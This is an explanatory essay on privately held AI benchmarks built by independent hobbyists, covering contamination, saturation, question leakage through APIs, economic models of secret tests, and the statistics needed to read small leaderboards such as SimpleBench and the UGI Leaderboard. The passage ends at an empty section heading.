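# Private AI Evaluations Built by Independent Hobbyists: Trust, Bias and Oversight

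## What is a privately held evaluation, and who makes them?

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Universities, companies and government institutes build many of the best-known ones. Others come from hobbyist evaluators, individuals who write the questions, run the models and publish the scores without the backing of an employer or institution.

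A private evaluation is one whose maker withholds all or most of the questions, the answer key or the scoring from the public. With an open benchmark, anyone can inspect the questions, answers and scoring code and rerun the test. Hobbyists mostly keep their questions private so that future models don't train on them, but this also prevents readers from checking the questions. No organization licenses or audits these evaluators, so someone who picks a model from a hobbyist's private ranking is relying on a stranger's work without seeing most of it.

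### From a question to a ranking

Testers call a single question or task an item. *LLM Quantization Tests*, by big-stupid-jellyfish, prints a few items from a hobbyist test and withholds the full set. One item asks how many years after Magic the game Battle Spirits came out. A model has to recognise that Magic means the card game Magic: The Gathering, recall the two games' release years, 1993 and 2008, and subtract. The answer key, the list of responses that count as correct, contains the number 15.

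A program sends each item to the model, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program query another company's model). A short script can mark replies that are just a number or a multiple-choice letter, but longer answers need a person or a model judge, an AI model that grades the answers of other models. In *Welcome to Kubi's Benchmark*, Kubi describes a one-person test from 2026 that uses both scripts and a model judge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sees the correct answer and gives a pass or a fail, while custom scripts for particular questions can award partial marks. The time one person has for marking tends to limit what a hobbyist test covers. Kubi first included coding questions but removed them because marking them by hand took too long, even for one model.

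The last step is aggregation, which combines the marks into one score, and the method used can change the result a good deal. Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kubi gives the example of a model that scores 5, 0, 0 and 4 in four runs of a five-point question. Kubi averages the runs and awards 2.25, but says many other tests count a question as passed if any one run succeeds, a rule that would give the same four answers full marks.

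The totals go into a leaderboard. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, defines leaderboards in its *Leaderboards documentation* as rankings of models by their performance on given tasks. A model's rank holds for those tasks and may not carry over to other work. Dartmouth College's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* describes how a writer there tried to find the best of the models that the college offers its staff and students. After days of research, the writer concluded that there was no single best one.

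### Contamination and saturation

Developers train language models on a large share of the public internet, so a test published online can end up in the training data. When a model has learned from test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, its score partly measures memory. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, repeats a well-known sign of contamination from 2023, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if GPT-4 had memorised the older answers.

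Tests also become less useful through saturation, when top models score so alike that a test no longer separates them. Truong and colleagues note that GLUE, an open benchmark of language understanding, became saturated within a year of its launch. Much harder tests have since become saturated too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

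Hiding the questions helps against contamination but not saturation, since a model that is good enough will pass a hidden test as easily as an open one. Changing the scoring rule sometimes helps with saturation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try, which leaves almost no difference to rank them by. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

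### What a maker can hide

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Benchmark content consists of the items, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a reply matches the key, and the method of aggregating the results. Benchmark design is the statement of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. That evidence concerns what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A test of "reasoning" that mostly rewards general knowledge has poor construct validity, even if its maker marks the answers carefully.

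Truong and colleagues map evaluations on two axes, the openness of their content and the openness of their design. HELM, a Stanford project with 42 scenarios and seven metrics, is in the fully open corner because Stanford publishes the prompts, model outputs, scoring scripts and documentation. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, is in the closed corner. The face-recognition tests of NIST, the US standards institute, combine secret images with published protocols and detailed reports. The SAT, the American college admission test, is similar in that the College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues favour this combination of private content and public design.

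Truong and colleagues' map is rough. They put SEAL in the closed corner but also credit Scale AI with openly sharing its methodology. They class Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models, as having private content because nobody knows the next prompt in advance, yet they also write that its operators release the prompts and votes. All of their case studies come from institutions or organised teams. Lone hobbyists, by contrast, tend to publish parts of the content, such as marking rules, model settings and a few sample items, but offer little of what Truong and colleagues mean by design. A validity study like the College Board's, for example, requires years of data on what happened to the test-takers afterwards.

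A one-person test is easier to judge if readers consider the items, the method and the evaluator separately, which arguments about "black box" benchmarks often fail to do. If the items are hidden, readers cannot see the questions, though they may know exactly how the evaluator asked and marked them. If the method is hidden, readers don't know the marking rule, the model settings or the number of runs, so they could not reproduce the score even with a full list of the questions. If the evaluator's identity is hidden, readers cannot look up an employer, a financial interest or a professional record. An evaluator can disclose one of these and hide another, for example by publishing under a real name without explaining the scoring, or by documenting every setting under a pseudonym.

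### Some hobbyist tests

SimpleBench is probably the easiest of these tests to explain to someone outside the field. Its author is Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained and gives only his first name. His team says the test has over 200 multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations, and what it calls "linguistic adversarial robustness", meaning trick questions. In *SimpleBench*, the independent research institute Epoch AI describes the questions as not especially difficult for humans to understand. In *Simple Bench*, Philip initially described them as "fully private, preventing contamination", and reported that specialists with doctorates had vetted them. The project now publishes its code and a small sample of the questions, and keeps the rest private.

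Philip claimed early on that English speakers could score 90% or more on the test while the leading models stayed under 50%. The team later put the human baseline at 83.7%, based on nine participants. According to Tabbit, a third-party site that summarises the method, each participant answered 25 questions chosen at random from the 200 or more, all with six options. That comes to 225 answers, or about one per question.

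Models have since caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview had an early top score of 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%, and in September 2026 Tabbit listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The team used to claim in its subtitle that everyday human reasoning still surpasses frontier models, but it has crossed out the words "Still Surpasses". The models lead people by about three points, though, and the human baseline rests on 225 answers, so it could easily be off by five points in either direction. A larger human sample would help settle whether models are ahead.

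An evaluator called llm2014 runs a Chinese-language project that changes its test questions every month and discloses none of them, to guard against leaks and overfitting, which here means tuning a model to one particular test. SourcePulse's *llm_benchmark*, a summary on a site that tracks software projects, reported in May 2026 that the test had 30 questions with 240 test cases on logic, mathematics, programming and human intuition. Each question is worth up to ten points, in proportion to the scoring points the model gets right. A model receives nothing for a guess without valid reasoning, and scores zero on the whole question if it breaks the required output format.

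The marking rules are fairly clear in outline, but the summary contradicts itself about repeated runs, describing the results as both the average of three runs and the highest of the three. Because the questions change each month, llm2014 expects scores to move by about four points from one month to the next, so a model that gains three points has not necessarily improved. llm2014 also warns readers that the test is neither authoritative nor comprehensive.

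The pseudonymous developer oobabooga, known for a popular program for running language models on a home computer, for some time kept a ranking based on private questions, but it has fallen behind new model releases. oobabooga's newer project, localbench, is narrower and measures how much quantization degrades a model. Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so it fits on a smaller machine. Dozens of quantized copies of the same model, made by volunteers, may be in circulation.

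This test uses the original model as its answer key. oobabooga runs the original and the copy on the same text and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), compares the probabilities that the two assign to what comes next, using the 40 most likely candidates from each. The score is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and zero means that the copy behaves exactly like the original. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes the procedure in enough detail for a competent programmer to build something similar. It describes the test data, about 250,000 tokens in six categories, but does not include it, and a reader asked in the comments whether any of it was available to download. The results are also partly private. In *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, oobabooga (2026) compared 87 quantized copies from seven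 uploaders for paying subscribers.

The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard measures behaviour as well as ability. The pseudonymous DontPlanToEnd built it for people who want to know which models will answer questions that others refuse, and whether the answers are any good. In a late-2024 Hugging Face discussion, *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, DontPlanToEnd admitted to prompting each model by hand and called automation "long overdue". A reader noticed that every score for willingness to answer was a rounded multiple of 10/11, worked out that the score was based on 11 questions, and put the whole test at 65. The reader assumed the test was private because that made it harder to game. DontPlanToEnd was already planning a larger set of questions, and the scoring, which includes a measure of writing quality, has changed since.

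The public parts of DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* are the results file and the code that displays it. An older snapshot of the project shows one contributor and 331 recorded changes. By mid-2026 the leaderboard had about 1,800 likes on Hugging Face, up from 283 in that snapshot, and its maker was still updating it. DontPlanToEnd's profile page lists no public datasets and gives no name or employer.

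Kubi's test, which averages multiple runs, is a compromise between secrecy and openness. On the first of each month, Kubi runs the test, publishes questions worth about 10% of the total points, and replaces them with new ones. The current questions stay hidden, but after some months readers will have a fair idea of what sort of questions Kubi writes. To reduce personal bias, Kubi also keeps a second leaderboard, on which a question loses value if every model solves it and gains value if none does. However, Kubi's published configuration allows the companies that run the models to collect data from the requests, so the hidden questions may still reach the companies best placed to train on them.

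### Governance without an authority

Nobody can make and enforce rules for hobbyists like llm2014 or DontPlanToEnd, so "governance" here has a looser meaning than usual. It covers the pressures that make a hobbyist behave well, or at least discourage bad behaviour. These include norms, such as stating the settings and admitting the limits of a small test, and reputation, which matters to people who work in public under a stable name, even an invented one. Voluntary disclosure and outside audits can supply some of the information readers lose when questions are hidden, and readers can ignore any test they distrust.

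SimpleBench shows how unevenly these pressures work. In his newsletter, Signal to Noise, Philip introduced a page that gathers the benchmarks he follows most. He told readers that Epoch AI or Scale AI had independently checked almost all of the scores, and an asterisk marks the SimpleBench scores as his own. He disclosed this honestly, but it means the test he wrote lacks the check he valued in the others. He had also invited sponsorship and paid work such as testing unreleased models, and readers know of that interest only because he announced it.

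Companies and institutes also run private tests, with resources that hobbyists lack. Scale AI employs subject experts to write its hidden questions, and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, requires the providers whose models it tests to agree not to retain the data. These organisations can also have larger conflicts of interest than hobbyists do. Scale AI supplies training data to clients, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the company's test questions.

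Readers are free to disagree with hobbyist tests, and some do. *UGI Index*, by darkc0de, recombines the published UGI results to suit one person's needs. It combines three parts UGI score, two parts general intelligence and one part writing, then multiplies the result by the model's willingness to answer. darkc0de calls this a personal "rule of thumb", and anyone who prefers other weights can apply them to the public results file. However, darkc0de has to take the four scores in the formula as DontPlanToEnd computed them.

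## Does keeping the questions secret protect a test?

Secrecy works well at keeping a test's questions out of training data, but it does much less about the test's other problems. The protection also weakens with use, because testing a company's model through an API means sending the questions to that company.

### How a published test loses its value

The simplest problem is that test questions get copied into training data. *thoughts on causal isolation of ai evaluation benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people also publish solutions to the questions, and these end up in the training data too. All of this can happen without anyone cheating.

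A model can score much higher on a test if it has seen the questions during training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Schaeffer (2023) trained a model directly on test data and got nearly perfect accuracy. It also cites an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million test items. In another 2024 study, Deng and colleagues removed parts of real test questions and asked models to fill the gaps. GPT-4 did this with an accuracy that is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions before.

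A model can also learn the format of a test without seeing the questions. Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, which found that on some of these tests a model can learn to pick the right option without reading the question. ARC Prize found a subtler case with its own puzzles, which are grids of coloured squares that language models receive as plain numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that human players see. The model had evidently learned how these puzzles work, even if it had never seen that particular one.

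A developer may also train selectively, focusing on the kinds of task that popular tests contain and neglecting everything else. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, call this "biased overtraining" and treat it separately from contamination, since it doesn't require any leaked questions. For example, a developer who wanted a better SimpleBench score could read the public sample, hire people to write thousands of similar trick questions, and train on those. If the model really got better at trick questions, its score would be accurate, and readers would be misled only if they took it as evidence of good everyday reasoning in general.

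Hiding the questions prevents copying unless they leak. It does less to stop developers from training for the format, because most hobbyists describe the format and publish a few sample items. It does almost nothing to prevent selective training, since a developer only needs to know the test's subject. An evaluator could hide the subject and format too, but then nobody would know what the scores meant.

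### How hidden questions get out

People who take a secret exam can pass on only what they remember, though that has been enough to damage some human test banks. Testing an AI model exposes the questions much more. Truong and colleagues point out that with every API call, an evaluator has to send the full text of a question to a company that may log it.

When a hobbyist tests a model that runs on a company's servers, the company receives every question and may store them. If it trains on customer data, or searches its logs for prompts that its model handled badly, some of the questions may end up in the training data for its next model. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to write the answers or get them from a stronger model. A hobbyist who tests models from eight companies gives the questions to all eight. Outsiders can't see what companies do with their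 logs, so they don't know how often private questions reach training data this way.

Using a model as the judge exposes the answers as well as the questions. Kubi's judge is a Google model, so Google also receives the answer key for the questions the judge marks. Evaluators can keep both private by running models on their own machines, but most of the strongest models can't be downloaded and are available only through an API.

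Published scores leak information too, although more slowly. A developer can submit several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Truong and colleagues repeat a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. Part of the gain is luck. Suppose 27 versions were equally good, and chance moved each one's score by about three points, which is typical for a test of 200 questions. The best of the 27 would on average score about six points too high. If the developer then builds the next versions from the winner, the model may gradually fit the quirks of the hidden questions.

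I would expect this to matter less for hobbyist tests than for Chatbot Arena.

Hobbyists mostly test models after release and post one score for each, so developers get little feedback. There is also some evidence that trial and error does less harm than it might seem. *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026) studies AI agents that improve machine-learning systems by repeatedly checking them against a benchmark. The strategies the agents learn can be compressed into a few tokens, which leaves no room to memorise the answers to a long test. This makes tuning against published scores less worrying, but it doesn't help when the questions themselves are in the training data.

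Hidden questions also leak because evaluators reuse them. Kubi replaces about a tenth of the test's points each month, so a typical question stays in use for roughly ten months. During that time, Kubi sends it to every new model several times. llm2014 avoids this by changing the questions every month, but writing that many by hand is a lot of work for one person.

Generating questions automatically could reduce the work. Liang and colleagues build a new test every six months from recent research papers, use it once, and then publish it marked as expired. Their program creates questions that require a model to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose which removed sentences belong in the gaps, or identify which passage comes next. When they generated one test 32 times from the same papers, a small Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. So the method is stable,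 but it can only produce questions about how texts fit together. It would not help someone like DontPlanToEnd, who wants to know which models refuse to answer.

### What ARC Prize can ask for

ARC Prize Foundation takes more care over leaks than a hobbyist could. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes three levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. The foundation has to send the semi-private tasks to outside companies to test commercial models. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private tasks, which decide the foundation's competition.

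ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, has 120 semi-private and 120 fully private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It also has 400 public training tasks, which its makers carried over from the first version. Reusing them does little harm, because they are meant to teach the format and don't count towards the reported scores.

Companies must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but the foundation accepts that some may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also turns off web search during tests, because a model's search queries could reveal parts of a hidden task.

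The foundation also compares each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the public tasks are easier, so a model should do somewhat better on them. If that gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working once models get nearly everything right, as GPT-6 Astra does on ARC-AGI-3, because the gap will then be close to zero whether or not anything has leaked.

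A hobbyist can easily copy some of these measures, such as switching off web search and writing a public set of questions, of about equal difficulty, to compare with the hidden one. The retention agreements are much harder to get. ARC Prize has contracts and personal contacts with the developers, who want a verified score on a famous test. A hobbyist gets the standard terms, like any other customer. Some services let customers refuse data collection, and a careful evaluator should use that option, but it protects the questions less than a negotiated contract does. Even ARC Prize has to trust the companies to delete the tasks.

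Scale AI has a stricter rule. Truong and colleagues note that it blocks models that may already have been exposed to its prompts through an API. A hobbyist who applied that rule to whole companies could test each company only once with each set of questions.

### Do private tests last longer?

If secrecy protects tests, we might expect private tests to stay useful longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues checked this in a study presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They collected 60 text-based benchmarks, mainly from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

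Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that any model has reached. They measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, the amount by which it might vary through chance. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when it is large.

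On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study puts the standard error at about 3.4 points, which gives an R of about 0.3 and an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

The study found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, but this number depends heavily on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues didn't want very large tests to dominate the results, so they replaced the number of questions with its square root. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had about 22 questions. Using the full 500 gives an index of about 0.14, which would move MATH-500 from the highest of the study's five bands to the second lowest. When the researchers used the full counts for all the benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% stayed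 in the same band. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Private benchmarks were not systematically less saturated than public ones. In a statistical model that included all the properties, age and size had the most consistent effects. Older tests were more saturated and larger tests less so, while whether a test was public or private had no reliable effect. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that once developers know what sort of questions a test contains, hiding the exact questions no longer keeps the scores distinguishable.

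This is weak evidence against secrecy, mainly because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could miss quite a large difference. The benchmarks were also well known, and several developers had used most of them in their own reports. Developers have the most reason to train for such tests. A hobbyist's test with a few thousand readers may age differently.

Saturation is the wrong measure of whether secrecy works, because tests also become saturated when models really learn the skill, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as being created and solved "with clockwork regularity", and much of that is real progress. If the best models all scored 97% on both a public test and a private one, the study would give the two tests the same index. But some of the models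 may have memorised the public test's answers, so the private scores would be much better evidence of what the models can do.

A better way to study secrecy is to give the same model public and hidden questions of the same kind. Liang and colleagues do something like this with their "rugged score", which divides the difference between a model's public and private results in each subject by the average of the two. A model with 80% on a public mathematics test and 60% on a private one would get 20/70, or about 0.29. But their private questions are about the order of sentences in research papers, which is quite different from solving mathematics problems, so some of the gap will come from the change of task. The comparison would be more convincing if the public and private questions had the same writer and were drawn at random from one pool.

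Hobbyists' tests are usually short, so chance hides small differences between good models sooner than it would on a test with thousands of questions. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fix this, and fresh questions don't guarantee a useful ranking either. LiveBench regularly updates its questions to limit contamination, but it had an index of 0.99, with its top models bunched at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since the models may have stalled well short of solving the test. They still recommend regular updates and rotating sets of hidden questions.

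### Why economists see a case for secrecy

Economists and computer scientists have a more theoretical argument for hiding parts of a test. They model testing as a game in which the evaluator chooses a rule and the developer then responds. Truong and colleagues review several of these models, none of which is specifically about AI benchmarks.

Braverman and Garg (2020) study a decision-maker who sorts people by features they can change at a cost. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70, someone with 68 has a strong reason to pay for two extra points, even if this makes them no better at anything useful. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from zero at 60 to certainty at 80, two extra points add only ten percentage points to that chance and may not be worth the money. Braverman and Garg show that some randomness of this kind is necessary to best balance making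 accurate decisions against limiting wasted effort.

Truong and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a hidden test with changing questions looks random to a developer. The argument seems right for a test like llm2014's but is less convincing for a fixed set of hidden questions, where the same model would get much the same score every time. Braverman and Garg doubted that secrecy was a practical solution, since "some information is bound to leak over time".

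Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an employer who gives a worker several tasks and hides how much each one counts. On a leaderboard that combines coding and writing, for example, a developer who finds coding easier would put nearly all their effort into it if they knew it made up 80% of the score. If the evaluator will instead toss a coin to decide which skill gets that weight, neglecting writing could lead to a very poor score, so a cautious developer works on both. Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that hiding the weights can work better than announcing any set of them, provided the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily.

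These conditions may not hold for hobbyist tests. A bad result on one small leaderboard probably does little harm to a large AI company, so the company has little reason to play safe. Both models also assume that the test matters enough to change what the developer does. If a company has never heard of a hobbyist's test, it won't train for it, and the main danger is that the questions get into the training data by accident. Secrecy also helps in that case, because it prevents the questions from being copied.

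Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who found that hiding a rule can make decisions less accurate when the decision-maker doesn't know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that when people pool what they learn about a hidden rule within groups, some groups end up much better placed to improve than others. Similarly, an AI company with dozens of scored models could learn more about a hidden test than a start-up with one.

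*Strategic Evaluation*, a newer paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, deals with AI benchmarks directly. It assumes that the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and that the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator picks tasks at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by training for everything that might come up. This produces a broadly useful AI model only if the developer's guesses about the test are close to what society needs.

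The benefit fades when the evaluator repeats the test, because the developer learns from each round which tasks tend to appear. Using fewer tasks per round slows this learning but makes the scores noisier. The paper proves an upper limit on the harm, and this limit grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks the developer has observed and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 in each round, the limit reaches a sixth of its maximum after four rounds and half after twenty. This is a worst case. The paper's experiment uses data from an existing benchmark to simulate developers, so it doesn't show how fast real companies learn.

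Hobbyists who rotate their questions guard against copying, but if the new questions are of the same kind, developers can still learn what the evaluator likes to ask. The model suggests that Kubi or llm2014 would have to keep adding new kinds of question, including ones they hadn't thought of when they started, to keep developers training broadly.

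## What can outsiders check without seeing the questions?

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a hidden test from its published scores, and more by running the same models on their own questions. For example, one reader of the UGI Leaderboard worked out how few questions one of its scores was based on, then argued with DontPlanToEnd about what that meant.

### Counting the hidden questions

In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, the discussion from late 2024, the reader AphidHf inferred the number of questions from the leaderboard's scores. The version at the time, which DontPlanToEnd has since replaced, scored each model's willingness to answer from 0 to 10. The scores were all rounded multiples of 10/11: 10, 9.1, 8.2, 7.3 and so on. Eleven questions produce exactly these scores if they count equally and a model either passes or fails each one. Twelve questions would have produced scores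 of 9.2 and 8.3, and with 22 some models would probably have scored in between, at 9.5 or 8.6.

This check only works on short tests. A score with one decimal place can take 101 values between 0 and 10, so on a test with more than about a hundred questions, almost any value is possible and the gaps between possible scores disappear. Partial marks, like those in Kubi's test, also fill the gaps.

DontPlanToEnd never confirmed the number. Another user in the same discussion quoted a willingness score of 8.5, which eleven equally weighted questions can't produce. That user may have misremembered an 8.2, or the marking may have been more complex than AphidHf assumed.

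DontPlanToEnd later stopped adding models in order to write enough new questions to double or triple the test, according to *Model Testing Paused During Update Transition*. DontPlanToEnd also planned to drop multiple-choice questions and add separate questions for general intelligence. The calculations below therefore apply to the old scores, not today's leaderboard.

### What eleven questions can show

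AphidHf wanted DontPlanToEnd to publish a Wilson interval with each score. This is a range of plausible values for a model's true pass rate, the share it would pass if it could answer an endless supply of similar questions. If a model passes a share p of n questions, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a model that passes all eleven questions, p is 1 and the top line comes to 1.175 plus or minus 0.175. Dividing by 1.349 gives an interval of 74% to 100%. The table shows the intervals for the four highest scores, and how often a model with a true pass rate of 80% would get each of them.

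| Questions passed | Score shown | 95% Wilson interval | Chance for a model with an 80% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 74% to 100% | 9% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 62% to 98% | 24% |
| 9 | 8.2 | 52% to 95% | 30% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 43% to 90% | 22% |

The more familiar formula for error bars, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an error of zero for a perfect score, as if eleven passes proved that a model would never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known pass rates and found that this formula usually understates the uncertainty, while Wilson intervals work well even on very small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 questions. Professionals are often no more careful than hobbyists, though. Arawjo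 cites a finding that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

AphidHf was right that nobody could tell scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 apart, but overstated some other claims. One was that a model with an 80% pass rate was "pretty likely" to pass all eleven questions by chance. The probability is 0.8^11, or about 9%. That still matters on a long leaderboard, because about nine of every hundred such models would get a perfect score.

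AphidHf also said that a model with a 7.3 was worse than one with a 10 "with 95% confidence". Fisher's exact test can check this from the totals alone. The lower-scoring model failed three questions and the other failed none. If the two were equally willing, all three failures would belong to the same model about 21% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not significant. A model would have to drop to six passes, a score of 5.5, to be significantly worse than one with eleven.

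Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian method that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. That method gives a probability of about 95% that the model with eleven passes is more willing than the other, so AphidHf's claim is defensible as a statement about what is probably true of these two models. However, the 95% interval for the difference between them still includes zero.

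A reader who searches the leaderboard for a striking gap is more likely to pick one produced by luck than a reader who chooses two models in advance. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and some will look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

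AphidHf estimated that a test needs about 400 questions to make the first decimal reliable. This is right for a pass rate written as a fraction, such as 0.8, because 400 questions give a margin of error of about 0.05. On the leaderboard's ten-point scale, that margin is half a point, so 400 questions would make only the whole number reliable, and the first decimal would require nearly 40,000.

Smaller increases in the number of questions still help a lot. If DontPlanToEnd tripled the willingness questions to 33, and one model passed all 33 while another passed 24, the same shares as before, Fisher's test would give a probability of about 0.2% instead of 21%.

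### Why chance matters when every model gets the same questions

DontPlanToEnd found the request confusing and asked, "So what would I be taking the standard deviation of?" DontPlanToEnd said the questions were not a random sample, every model got the same ones, and the settings were close to deterministic, so a model usually gave the same answers each time.

AphidHf answered by asking how likely a model that scored 9.1 would be to score 10 if DontPlanToEnd had written different questions on the same topics. The questions are a sample of all those the evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would give different scores.

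*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its method on treating a test's questions as random draws from a much larger unseen pool. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models that take a true-or-false test of 100 questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Each gives the same answers every time, so the second model wins by two however often an evaluator reruns the test. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so new questions could easily reverse the order.

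People who consult the UGI Leaderboard want to know how a model will respond to their own requests. DontPlanToEnd's position would make sense if they cared only about those eleven questions. Wang mentions a case like that, a driving theory test with published questions, where the point is to know the particular answers.

AphidHf suggested ranking models by the lower end of the Wilson interval, so that 9 passes out of 10 would count for less than 89 out of 100. DontPlanToEnd was right to be puzzled by this detail, because the method is useful when models answer different numbers of questions but leaves the order unchanged when they all answer the same number.

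DontPlanToEnd was also right that the questions were not a random sample, but this makes the scores less certain. The Wilson formula assumes independent questions. If four of the eleven covered the same topic, a model that refused one would probably refuse the others, so the test would provide less information than eleven independent questions. Miller found that accounting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage. The interval of 74% to 100% may therefore be too narrow.

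Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its replies, can make the choice of questions matter more. Suppose a model would pass one question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it may always pass the first and always fail the second. The scores then stop changing between runs, but two questions with similar odds get opposite results. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature in this way triples the smallest variance that an evaluator could reach by repeating the questions.

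AphidHf asked why anyone would use such settings on a private test, since they are usually meant to let other people repeat the test. The alternative was to allow some randomness and ask each question eight times, which would improve accuracy without new questions. In another of Miller's examples, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, eight answers per question would cut the variance of a score by 58%, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. Writing eight times as many questions would cut it by 88%.

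### What readers lose without the individual results

When two models take the same test, the most informative way to compare them is question by question. Only the questions that one model passes and the other fails help to separate them. Readers can already make this comparison for the scores of 11 and 8. The first model passed every question, so the two differ only on the three that the second failed. If two equally good models differed on three questions, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time, so the result is still not significant.

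On a longer test, readers can't work this out from the totals. If model A passes 160 of 200 questions and model B passes 150, the totals alone give a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good models) of about 0.23. If the two models differ on only 18 questions, 14 passed only by A and 4 only by B, an exact paired test gives about 0.03. If they differ on 60, split 35 to 25, it gives about 0.25. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases, although A is quite likely to be the better model in the first and may well not be in the second.

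Wang calculates that on HumanEval, an open test with 164 programming questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison shows a significant difference. A paired comparison reduces the required difference to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also found that, across many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's score and n is the number of questions. Outsiders can therefore estimate the error from the totals alone. For scores of about 86% on 200 questions, it is 2.5 points, so a gap of less than about five points could easily be luck. SimpleBench averages five runs per model, which should reduce the error somewhat, but the 0.1-point gap between its two leading models in September 2026 is still far too small to show which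 is better. The pattern has exceptions, which readers can't identify without the individual results.

None of these calculations allows for faulty marking. Arawjo shows that statistical tests run directly on a model judge's marks can produce false findings, even when the judge agrees well with people. Having people mark some of the same answers makes it possible to correct for the judge's errors, but outsiders can't do this without seeing the answers. Published error bars also deserve some suspicion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, another 2026 paper, cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

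### Agreement with other tests

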